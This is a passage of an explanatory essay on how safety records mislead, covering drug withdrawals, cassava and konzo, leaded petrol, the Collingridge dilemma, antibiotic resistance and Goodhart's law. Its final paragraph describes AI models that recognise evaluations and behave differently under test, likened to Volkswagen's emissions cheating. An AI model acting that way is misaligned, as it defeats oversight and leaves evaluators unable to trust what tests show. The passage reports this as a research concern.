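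If doctors under-reported every kind of reaction at the same rate, the ratios would not change, although smaller numbers would make them less reliable. But doctors report what they suspect, so under-reporting is probably worst for harms like rofecoxib's. People may also have reasons not to report reactions openly. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* describes repercussions for 11 clinicians who reported very serious reactions, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the reactions they reported.

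When a regulator accepts that a drug causes harm, it can add a warning to the label, advise some patients not to take the drug, write to doctors or, in the worst cases, end its sale. Withdrawal stops new harm quickly, but it does nothing for people already injured and is often limited to some countries. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that only 43 of the 462 products had left the market worldwide, and 179 had left it in just one country.

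### How often problems appear, and how long action takes

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these drugs, 32% had a later safety event, and the median time from approval to the first one was 4.2 years. Three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were official safety notices or new boxed warnings, the most serious kind of warning on a US label. *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 withdrawals (4.2%) among 528 drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009.

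The figure is higher for cancer drugs given accelerated approval, which companies can get by showing early signs of benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. But that count includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out. Only 6 of the 52 received a new boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons.

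Regulators are slow to withdraw drugs even after someone has reported an adverse reaction. Across the 462 products, Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of 6 years between the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country, or 3 years for drugs launched after 1960. Their earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), covered 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38 (47%) stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death. The first death is now reported sooner after launch, but the delay between that report and withdrawal has not shortened in 60 years.

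These delays look worse in hindsight than they were, given what people knew at the time. Both studies covered only drugs that regulators eventually withdrew, so they left out drugs whose alarming first reports turned out to be coincidences. The evidence for withdrawal was also usually thin, with nothing better than case reports for 71% of the 462 products. Withdrawing every drug after its first alarming report would remove dangerous drugs sooner, but would also take many useful ones away from patients.

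### Harm from approving too early and too late

Under this system, some patients have to be harmed before anyone learns of a rare reaction. If the reaction kills 1 in 10,000 and a million people start the drug each year, it kills about 100 people a year. At typical reporting rates, the regulator hears of about six of those deaths. If the drug is withdrawn after three years, about 300 people will have died, most of them unaware that the evidence on their drug was incomplete.

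Slower approval also kills people, though nobody can identify them. Suppose a new heart drug prevents one death a year for every 100 patients who take it, and 100,000 patients need it. A year's delay would lead to 1,000 more deaths. If the company spends that year giving the drug to another 3,000 people, the chance of seeing at least one case of the 1-in-10,000 reaction rises from 26% to 45%. That reaction would kill about 10 of the 100,000 patients. Waiting is clearly worse for a drug like this, but it would have been clearly better for thalidomide, because other sedatives existed and a delay would have done patients very little harm.

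This trade-off is difficult to measure. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year and done patients more harm than good. But fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too, so the amendments can't explain the whole fall.

The evidence on review speed is also mixed. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events, and drugs approved just before the FDA's deadline had 1.9 times the rate. Yet drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Perhaps reviews run closer to the deadline when the evidence is weaker. If so, the quality of the evidence matters more than the length of the review.

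The FDA is now moving towards requiring less trial evidence. In February 2026, two of its leaders at the time announced that it would normally require one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Former officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The draft guidance followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks it may leave the FDA having to justify any request for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

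One good trial can be enough to show that a drug works, especially when its mechanism is well understood. The case for relying on one trial is weaker for safety, because fewer patients usually take the drug before it goes on sale. Halving the number of patients doubles the upper bound on the rate of a reaction that none of them had. The FDA accepts that a trial may be large enough to prove a benefit but too small or short to establish safety, and says it may then ask for more data.

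Regulators could act faster on reports of harm without delaying new drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate reported deaths more quickly and consider suspending a drug early. A suspension can be reversed, so it is easier to justify on weak evidence, although patients who depend on the drug lose it in the meantime. Regulators can also change their minds more than once. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, 22 years after the first recorded death, allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

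## Cassava and leaded petrol, whose harms appear slowly

The harms of bitter cassava and leaded petrol could take years or decades to appear, which makes their cause hard to identify. A doctor who suspects a drug reaction knows which drug the patient took and when, but someone who has eaten the same root every day since childhood, or breathed the air of the same street, has no such clue. Amazonian cooks have relied on tradition instead of feedback, apparently with success. Governments relied on scientists to judge leaded petrol, and many governments allowed it for half a century or more.

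### How Amazonian cooks make bitter cassava safe

Cassava is a starchy root and a staple food for more than 800 million people. Its cells contain a compound called linamarin and, stored separately, the enzymes that break it down. Grating or chewing the root mixes them and releases hydrogen cyanide, which protects the plant from animals. *Improving Safety of Cassava Products* (Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and Jackson, 2022) gives a range from under 10 to 1,100 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of fresh root. International food standards class varieties below 50 milligrams per kilogram as sweet and those above it as bitter.

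The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon mostly grow cassava varieties with about 310 to 560 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. Even the one kind they regard as safe has about 170. In *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, Wilson and Dufour (2002) assume that the Tukanoans choose the toxic kinds partly because their yields are more consistent.

Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them into bread. All this takes about a quarter of a woman's day. The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide at each stage and found it kept falling until almost none was left.

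Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of human culture, made this procedure famous in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of his argument. He says that societies in the Americas have eaten bitter cassava for thousands of years without any sign of chronic cyanide poisoning, yet no cook could have learned from her own experience that the whole procedure was needed. Boiling alone reduces the bitter taste and prevents immediate symptoms such as vomiting. A mother who decided that taste was the point of the procedure, and dropped the steps that seemed unnecessary, would save hours of work and see no harm at first. Years or decades later, after thousands of meals, her family would develop swollen necks, nerve damage or weak legs.

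She would probably not learn much from her own household even if she suspected the bread. Suppose a shortcut eventually disables 3% of the people who eat the result, which is about the rate in some badly affected African villages. The chance that a household of six sees no case is

$$0.97^6\approx 0.83$$

so about five such households in six would conclude that the shortcut was safe. Cases also tend to cluster in families, which would leave even more households without one.

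### Whether slow selection can replace fast feedback

Henrich argues that cooks did not need to learn it. People tend to copy the healthy, successful and respected members of their community, and they copy the whole procedure because they cannot tell which steps matter. Families with a safer procedure stay healthier, so others copy them more often, and over many generations the procedure spreads without anyone working out why it is safer. Like natural selection, this process selects by results, and it works even when the harm takes twenty years to appear.

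Psychologists have found that people copy this way. In a typical experiment, someone opens a box to get a reward while participants watch, and adds several pointless steps. Adults and children copy those steps too, even when they think the experiment is over or the researchers have told them to leave out anything irrelevant. This supports Henrich's view that people preserve steps they do not understand. It also means they will preserve useless ones, so the age of a custom is only weak evidence that every part of it is useful.

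Evidence from Dufour herself supports a serious objection to the cassava case. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, asked her whether the final two-day wait made any difference to the bread. She told them that it improved the texture and gave a taste closer to sourdough, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread. The wait also takes time but hardly any effort. The laborious early steps have the obvious benefits of removing the bitterness and preventing immediate sickness. A cook could therefore have a good reason for every step without trusting her ancestors about any of them.

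This weakens the claim that the Tukanoans follow the procedure on faith, but doesn't settle the matter. Dufour says the preference for sour bread is strongly cultural, so people may have come to like the taste because they were already making bread that way. Mercier and Morin suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures to see which they prefer. Either way, the mother in Henrich's story is imaginary, and he offers no record of a family that dropped the last steps and became ill.

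If Mercier and Morin are right, cooks do get fast feedback on cassava, from its taste, which happens to favour a practice that also prevents slow harm. That protection would be fragile, because a cook who found a quicker way to make the bread taste right would lose it without noticing.

Slow selection works only if some families get the procedure wrong and suffer for it. Nobody recorded how many did, just as nobody recorded how many of the masons' arches fell. Conditions must also stay similar for generations, because a procedure that suited the grandparents' crop may not suit this year's.

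### Konzo

Konzo is a permanent paralysis of the legs that mostly affects children and young women in poor rural parts of Africa. It follows weeks of eating badly processed bitter cassava and too little protein. The paralysis comes on within days, so the harm is easier to notice than in Henrich's story, but a villager still has to connect it with a food that everyone has always eaten.

Diet matters because the body uses sulphur from protein to convert cyanide into the less harmful thiocyanate. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* (Banea, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) cites three outbreaks in which people who lived only 5 kilometres away and had fish or forest animals to eat had almost no konzo. A level of cyanide that is safe for one village may therefore be unsafe for another.

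Nobody knows how many people have konzo. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, count 6,788 cases in papers published up to 2009, but unofficial reports suggested at least 100,000 by 2000. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* gives the usual prevalence in affected areas as 1 to 5%, with occasional peaks of 20%.

Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues say that rural Africans learned to remove the cyanide from cassava, by drying and fermenting the roots, soon after the crop arrived in the sixteenth century. Some West Africans may already have known how to treat poisonous yams. Banea and colleagues warn that cassava is still spreading into places where people lack this knowledge. But many outbreaks of poisoning have happened among people who had a working method and stopped following it fully because of hunger, war or poverty.

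In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), for example, villagers soaked the roots for one or two days instead of the three or four needed. The crop can also change while the method stays the same. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) reports that a cassava plant short of water makes two to four times the normal amount of linamarin. If a traditional method removes 97% of the cyanide, roots that start with 300 milligrams per kilogram keep 9, just under the international limit of 10 for cassava flour. If drought triples the cyanide in the roots, the same method leaves 27. The cook has prepared the roots exactly as her mother did, but they now contain more cyanide than the method can reduce to a safe level.

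Both problems seem to have contributed to Mozambique's epidemic of 1981, a drought year. *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region* reports 34 cases per 1,000 people in one village, Acordos de Lusaka. Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated the disease, recalled in his book *Factfulness* that everyone knew cassava needed three days of processing. But the harvest was terrible and the government was paying record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold what they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. They knew the traditional method, but not how dangerous it was to skip it.

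### Tests of the wetting method

The wetting method is an extra step that removes most of the remaining cyanide from cassava flour. A cook mixes the flour with water and spreads it in a layer no more than a centimetre thick. Over two hours in the sun or five in the shade, enzymes in the flour break down much of the remaining linamarin, and the resulting cyanide gas escapes. The cook then makes porridge from the flour as usual.

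Researchers could see whether this worked without waiting for people to become paralysed. They used a kit with a colour chart to test children's urine for thiocyanate, which shows how much cyanide someone has eaten in the past few days. They considered children with more than 350 micromoles per litre at risk of konzo.

| Villages | Households using the method | Children above the limit before | Children above the limit at the end |
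|---|---|---|---|
| Six villages, DRC, 2013–14 | 68–94% | 17–48% | 0–8% |
| Acordos de Lusaka, Mozambique, 2012–14 | 30–40% | 10% | 0% |
| Mujocojo, Mozambique, 2012–14 | 30–40% | 6% | 4% |
| Cava, Mozambique, 2012–14 | below 30–40% | 52% | 17% |

The six Congolese villages had 144 people with konzo among 4,588 inhabitants. New cases had occurred every year since 2000 and reached 29 in 2013. Banea and colleagues found no new cases during the nine months after they taught the method, which cost about $16 per inhabitant. They had no comparison villages, and epidemics can end by themselves, so the absence of new cases doesn't prove that the method worked. But the cyanide in the flour fell from 19–41 parts per million to 8–12 over the same period, as we would expect if it did.

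The Mozambican results are harder to interpret. Hardly any new cases had appeared there since a drought in 2005, so the study could not show whether the method prevented konzo. In Acordos de Lusaka, no child was above the limit at the end of the study, although most households were not using the method. The village is close to a booming economic area, so perhaps people were eating better.

Nhassico and colleagues think Mozambican women used the method less because they saw no new cases. The Congolese women saw people become paralysed every year, so they had an obvious reason to spend the extra hours it took. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the explanation is plausible. It fits poorly with Henrich's account, because if people faithfully copied what respected neighbours taught them, the lack of visible cases should not have mattered so much. People seem more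 likely to follow even a good rule when they can see the harm it prevents, and a successful rule removes that harm.

Cyanide also seems to do damage that nobody sees. Nhassico and colleagues cite a study in which children from a konzo area, even those without konzo, did worse on cognitive tests than children from elsewhere. A parent could not notice this difference by looking at one child. Lead from petrol harmed children in a similar way in almost every country with cars.

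### The workers poisoned by leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in the engine, a problem called knock. The fuel went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive began to hallucinate and have convulsions. Five died within days and dozens fell ill. Workers at other plants died as well.

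This feedback was fast and visible, and people acted on it. New York and several other places banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925, when the US Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Needleman and Gee call the conference a "one day trial" in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Many experts there warned that leaded petrol would probably harm the public.

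Robert Kehoe, a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, told the conference that close observation and strict discipline among factory workers could eliminate the danger. He was largely right about acute poisoning, because a manager who sees men fall ill within days can find out which job poisoned them and change it. But safer factories did not show that millions of people could safely breathe small amounts for years.

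The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, whose investigators examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months. The committee found no good reason to prohibit the fuel, but it warned that wider use or longer experience might reveal slower kinds of harm, and recommended that research continue. The study was too short to detect such harm, and it included no children. Sales resumed in 1926. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, says that 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

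### Who controlled the evidence

For most of the next forty years, the industry paid for the research, and Kehoe directed much of it. He held that the body could get rid of lead and that people were safe below a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). He found lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and took this as evidence that some lead in the body was natural, but the villagers ate from pottery with a lead glaze.

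The geochemist Clair Patterson found the error in this reasoning while measuring the age of the Earth. Lead from the air and from laboratory equipment kept contaminating his samples, and he had to build an unusually clean laboratory to get rid of it. In 1965 he argued that Americans typically had about a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as people would have had before industry. Kehoe had treated the lead levels in his comparison group as normal, but those people were contaminated too.

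Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes Kehoe as the lead industry's designated spokesman and asks why it took 2 years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. Needleman was a leading opponent of the industry, but the industry's own statements support his account. The Oxford Lead Symposium quotes Associated Octel, a British manufacturer, saying in 1981 that there was no evidence that lead from petrol had made any group of the general population ill. New Zealand's energy minister said in 1986 that nobody had proved a link between lead in petrol and lead in people, though a review by a New Zealand scientist that year attributed a third of the lead in blood to petrol.

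Some of the researchers who found no harm seem to have been honest but were measuring the wrong thing. Brian Commins recalled in 2015 that he and his colleagues had measured lead in the air of British streets and found only a few micrograms per cubic metre. They found no firm evidence of a significant health problem, and the official Lawther Report of 1980 was similarly reassuring. Mike Sutton, who tells this story in *Chemistry World*, also quotes Derek Bryce-Smith, a chemist and early critic of leaded petrol. Bryce-Smith thought many of his colleagues were reluctant to support him because oil companies funded their research.

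### Measuring the harm to children

Lead damages the developing brain, but a child who loses a few IQ points looks like any other child. In 1979 Needleman published a study that estimated children's past exposure from the lead stored in their shed baby teeth. Children with a lot of lead in their teeth scored about 4 points lower on IQ tests than children with little.

Such a difference is large enough to find if someone looks for it. IQ scores have a standard deviation σ of 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ of 4 points at the usual significance level, a study needs roughly

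$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{15.7\times15^2}{4^2}\approx 220$$

children in each group. The difficulty was to find the groups. When almost everyone breathes the same pollutant, few children are available for comparison, and those who have more lead are often poorer, which also affects test scores. Researchers needed several long studies that followed children from infancy before most of them agreed that low levels of lead did harm.

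The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly to protect health and partly because lead quickly ruins catalytic converters, which remove other pollutants from exhaust gases. Carmakers could see a ruined converter far sooner than anyone could see lead's effect on a child.

The reduction then provided the best evidence of where people's lead had come from. In a national health survey, average blood lead fell from 14.6 µg/dL in early 1976 to 9.2 in early 1980, closely following the decline in lead used in petrol. By 1988–91 the average was 2.8. Food companies were also removing lead solder from cans, so petrol does not explain the whole fall. Since 2021 the US government has used 3.5 µg/dL to identify young children with unusually high levels, compared with the 80 that Kehoe thought safe for adults.

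In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated how much IQ Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead. For people who were small children after 1976, they used blood tests from national surveys. For earlier decades, which had no such surveys, they estimated children's blood lead from sales of leaded petrol. They applied published estimates of how IQ falls as blood lead rises and added up the losses by year of birth. The total was about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, and people born in the late 1960s had lost almost 6 on average.

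This figure is uncertain. The estimates for the worst years rely on petrol sales instead of blood tests, and the total includes lead from paint, pipes and food. The figure could be quite wrong and the loss would still be huge, since an average loss of only 1 point would add up to more than 300 million points.

European countries agreed in 1998 to phase out leaded petrol and finished in 2005. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. A government can stop sales much as it can withdraw a drug, but the lead stays in soil for decades, and nobody can restore the IQ points that children have lost.

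### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. People could easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his explanation that by then the technology is part of the whole economic and social fabric.

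Collingridge knew the lead case well, having co-written a 1978 chapter on strategies for controlling lead. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of his work by Genus and Stirling, also connects him with the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field and their mistakes become official limits.

Leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. By the 1970s refineries and engines depended on lead, so removing it was expensive. But people already had warnings in 1925, though not proof, and the companies that profited from the fuel went on to pay for most of the research that might have proved the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. Companies therefore had a stronger reason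 to defend leaded petrol than any individual had to study it.

Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve the problem, because he expected people to go on making mistakes. He wanted them to choose technologies that make mistakes easier to find and correct:

- *Decisions that are easy to correct.* Collingridge called this property "corrigibility". He preferred options with a low "control cost", which is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with the lower fixed costs, since less money is lost if people abandon it.
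- *Flexible systems.* Many small units are easier to change than a few huge ones, and keeping several technologies in use avoids dependence on any of them. He studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle as examples of inflexible technology, with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure.
- *Errors that are cheap and quickly found.* A technology is "insensitive to error" if people can discover and fix a mistake in a short time, and if the mistake makes little difference to the final result.

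He also wanted continued monitoring of technologies already in wide use and open criticism of the experts who defend them. His advice would have helped with lead. In the 1920s engineers knew that alcohol also prevented knock, and keeping it in commercial use would have made lead easier to abandon. Regular blood tests of children would have shown their exposure decades before anyone could measure its effect on intelligence.

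Being able to correct a technology helps less when evidence of its harm appears slowly. A company could have stopped adding lead to petrol at any time in 1930, when stopping would still have cost little, but it had no evidence that would have forced it to. A household can also change how it prepares cassava tomorrow, and do so inexpensively, but people who already have konzo will not recover.

Keeping a technology flexible can also cost more, because large systems are often cheaper to run. Genus and Stirling mostly admire Collingridge, but they accept that his preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems like climate change, which seem to require large and rapid ones. They add that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say but never explained how to identify them or give them influence against powerful companies. Children exposed to leaded petrol in the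 1930s, for example, were unborn or too young to take part in the 1925 conference. Other critics think he separated technology too sharply from society, as if people first build a thing and then decide how to control it.

*Driverless, not thoughtless?* (2026) extends his idea in a study of Norway's rules for automated vehicles. Norway first allows trials and plans to write permanent rules later. The study argues that this approach wrongly assumes officials can settle whether a technology works before they discuss what it should be for. It proposes "dual corrigibility", which means people should be able to correct both particular decisions and the general direction of development.

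The distinction fits the history of leaded petrol. After 1925, managers corrected many decisions about ventilation and handling in the factories, while the plan to put lead in most of the world's petrol went ahead. Still, dual corrigibility is only a guiding principle, drawn from one country's law and the first trial under it. The people who wanted to reconsider leaded petrol in the 1930s would also have needed independent research and a government willing to act on it.

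## Antibiotics, which act on organisms that adapt

Evidence about an antibiotic goes out of date because bacteria adapt to the drug. Penicillin, for example, stopped working against many infections it had once cured reliably. Evidence about lead stays valid because lead harms a child's brain today just as it did in 1925.

### Penicillin before anyone knew how it worked

Doctors began treating patients with penicillin in the early 1940s, and it was widely available by 1945. They could easily see that it worked. *Staphylococcus aureus* is a bacterium that many healthy people carry. Before penicillin, it killed as many as 80% of patients when it got into the blood, according to *Using genomics to understand meticillin- and vancomycin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus infections*. Penicillin greatly improved these patients' chances.

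Researchers took much longer to learn how penicillin killed bacteria. In 1946 the bacteriologist J. P. Duguid watched treated cells swell and burst, and suspected that it interfered with the cell wall (American Society for Microbiology, *How Penicillin Illuminated Bacterial Physiology*, 2022). A decade later the geneticist Joshua Lederberg could still quote a review that called the mechanism obscure (*Mechanism of Action of Penicillin*, 1957).

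Lederberg had better evidence that penicillin targeted the cell wall. In ordinary broth, growing bacteria burst within an hour or two of exposure to penicillin. In a concentrated sugar solution, which keeps fragile cells from taking in too much water, they swelled into spheres but survived, and they recovered once the penicillin was gone. Penicillin did not kill cells that had stopped growing, so it probably blocked the building of new wall rather than damaging the existing wall.

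In 1965 Donald Tipper and Jack Strominger proposed that penicillin can block the enzyme that links the short chains holding the bacterial cell wall together, because it resembles the end of those chains. By then doctors had been using penicillin on a mass scale for about twenty years, and most staphylococci in hospitals had become resistant to it.

### How the record expired

The first sign of resistance came before penicillin was on sale. In 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain left penicillin with an extract of *E. coli* for three hours. *The Silent Pandemic* reports that the penicillin could then no longer stop bacteria growing. The extract contained penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys the drug. In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon reported resistance in *S. aureus* from patients. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* gives the number of resistant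 strains as four.

Resistance then spread quickly. *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?* (Chambers, 2001) estimates that a quarter of hospital strains were resistant within about six years of the drug's introduction. In Danish blood samples from 1957 to 1966, 85 to 90% of hospital infections were resistant.

Chemists responded with methicillin, a modified penicillin that penicillinase could not break down, and British doctors began using it in 1959. A reference laboratory in London tested more than 5,000 strains of *S. aureus* over the following year. In October 1960 it found three that resisted methicillin, all from one hospital. *Celbenin* (1961), the first report of methicillin resistance, appeared in the *British Medical Journal* on 14 January.

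In 1960 it was correct to conclude that methicillin resistance was very rare, since only three strains in 5,000, or 0.06%, were resistant. By the end of 1998, Chambers reports, nearly 50% of *S. aureus* samples from American intensive care units were resistant, roughly 800 times the earlier share.

None of the people who carried the three London strains had taken methicillin. Harkins, Pichon and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 209 early samples to find out where the resistance came from (*Methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus emerged long before the introduction of methicillin*, 2017). They estimate that this group of strains picked up the resistance gene in the mid-1940s, some 14 years before doctors had the drug, and that heavy use of penicillin then favoured the strains that carried it. *Emergence of methicillin resistance predates the clinical use of antibiotics* (Larsen, Raisen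 and colleagues, 2022) places the origin of methicillin resistance earlier still.

The chemists had a partial theory, since they knew about penicillinase and designed methicillin to withstand it. But the resistant strains had a different defence, a wall-building enzyme that methicillin binds to poorly.

### How selection works

A bacterium can become resistant through a copying error in its DNA or by receiving a gene from another bacterium. Antibiotic treatment then kills the susceptible bacteria that compete with it.

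Suppose a billion bacteria circulate in a hospital and 1,000 of them are resistant. Each round of treatment kills 99% of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones. After the first round, about 10 million susceptible bacteria and 1,000 resistant ones remain. If both kinds then multiply a hundredfold, the population returns to about a billion, but 100,000 of them are now resistant.

In general, let *r*₀ be the starting ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria, and let *s*ᵣ and *s*ₛ be the shares of each that survive a round. After *n* rounds the ratio is

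$$r_n=r_0\left(\frac{s_r}{s_s}\right)^n=10^{-6}\times100^{\,n}$$

| Round | Resistant share before treatment | Bacteria killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 3 | 1% | 98% |
| 4 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

A doctor who watched only treatment results would see almost no change for three rounds, and by the fifth the drug would be useless. But a laboratory that counted resistant bacteria could see their share rise a hundredfold after the first round.

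Real selection is messier, because the immune system kills many of the survivors and resistance can build up gradually. Barber (1961), in *Methicillin-resistant staphylococci*, grew 18 strains on plates containing methicillin, transferring each one 40 to 50 times. All of them became more resistant, and eight could eventually grow in at least 100 micrograms per millilitre. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, had warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people might buy the drug in shops, take too little of it, and make their microbes resistant (quoted in ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics*).

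### How many people resistance kills

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) gives the latest global estimate. It attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistant bacteria (95% uncertainty interval 1.00 to 1.28 million) and associates 4.71 million deaths with them. The World Health Organization (WHO) was still using these figures in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

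The two totals differ because one compares resistant infections with no infection, and the other compares them with infections by an ordinary strain. If 200 patients die of resistant infections, and 150 of them would have died even if the strain had been ordinary, then all 200 deaths are associated with resistance but only 50 are attributable to it.

Nobody can count such deaths directly, so Naghavi and colleagues estimated them. They began with deaths that involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and divided these by type of infection and then by bacterium. They estimated how often each bacterium resisted each drug, and how much this raised the risk of death. They had 520 million records, but the data for dividing up sepsis deaths came from only 23 countries, and statistical models filled in the rest.

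A study that followed patients suggests the total may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes how Yin Mo and colleagues tracked 9,496 people with severe infections in 41 Asian hospitals. Within 28 days, 37.7% of patients with resistant infections had died, compared with 30.0% of the others. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, the researchers attributed 19.8% of deaths to resistance, compared with 10.5% in earlier modelling. The study covered only bloodstream infections and pneumonia caught in hospital, so it doesn't justify doubling the global figure.

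### Passive and adaptive objects

Stone arches, boilers and lead are passive. A boiler can corrode, but inspecting it does not favor corrosion that is harder to detect. Bacteria are adaptive because an antibiotic kills the susceptible ones and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so using the drug makes resistance more common.

A penicillin tablet is passive too, and one from 1945 could match one made today. But a cure depends on both the tablet and the infection, so a doctor should count each treatment of an infection as one unit. Those treatments changed as the bacteria adapted, even though the tablet stayed the same.

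Selection breaks the rule of three's assumption of a constant failure rate. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of failure at the *i*th use, the chance of a clean record is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Setting this to 0.05, with every *p*ᵢ small, gives a sum of about 3. So the average failure rate over the past *n* uses is probably below 3/*n*, but the next use could have any failure rate. Selection also undermines the assumption of independence, because a resistant strain spreads between patients and makes treatments fail in clusters.

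Each course of penicillin adds to the evidence about the drug, but it also selects for resistant bacteria that make the earlier evidence obsolete. Boiling water in a kettle adds evidence without this effect.

Doctors and health officials can collect fresh evidence of resistance by monitoring samples from many hospitals and by testing a patient's own bacteria before choosing a drug. A recent test on that patient's bacteria is better evidence of whether a drug will work than thousands of cures from ten years ago.

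People can also use antibiotics less, which means fewer rounds of selection. Chambers calls this essential, but the near-term benefit may be modest. In *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (2026), Singer and colleagues compared antibiotic use and resistance across 114 countries. They estimate that 10% less use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths a year from resistance, or roughly 3% of the total that Naghavi and colleagues attribute to it. Comparisons between countries are a weak guide to what would happen if one country cut its use. In poor countries, restrictions could also keep antibiotics from people who need them.

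Rotation means not using a drug for a while in the hope that susceptible bacteria will take over again. This can happen only if resistance puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. In the example above, four rounds of treatment raised the resistant share from one in a million to 99%. If resistant bacteria lost 10% of their numbers relative to susceptible ones in each round without the drug, they would need about 175 rounds to fall back to one in a million.

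### People who adapt to a rule

People can adapt much faster than bacteria, because their behaviour can change without natural selection. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

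If a health ministry rewards hospitals for prescribing fewer courses of antibiotics, a doctor can meet the target by prescribing one long course instead of two short ones. The number of courses falls, but the bacteria are exposed to just as much of the drug.

The American economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists were using past data to predict the effects of new policies, but people take a policy into account when they decide what to do. If a government tries to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation, for example, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and raise wages and prices to match. The relationship between inflation and unemployment in the old data then disappears.

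The rule of three assumes that future exposures happen under the same conditions as past ones, and a new policy can change those conditions. For example, nobody has robbed the US gold vault at Fort Knox in about 90 years. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one robbery every 30 years, but this bound applies only while the guards are there. The record doesn't support dismissing the guards, because it comes from years in which robbers knew about them.

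Officials therefore need to start a new record when they change a rule, even if the old one was long. They can also check a target against a measure that hospitals have no reason to manipulate. If the ministry tracked resistance in patients' samples, for example, it could see that fewer courses had made no difference to it. Changing what inspectors look at from year to year works a little like rotating drugs, because it gives people less time to adapt to any one measure.

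### Agents that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Their behaviour in a test may therefore differ from their ordinary behaviour, just as a restaurant cook may wash his hands more carefully while a hygiene inspector is present. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently under test by design until investigators exposed this in 2015. Software in the cars detected the pattern of a laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then.

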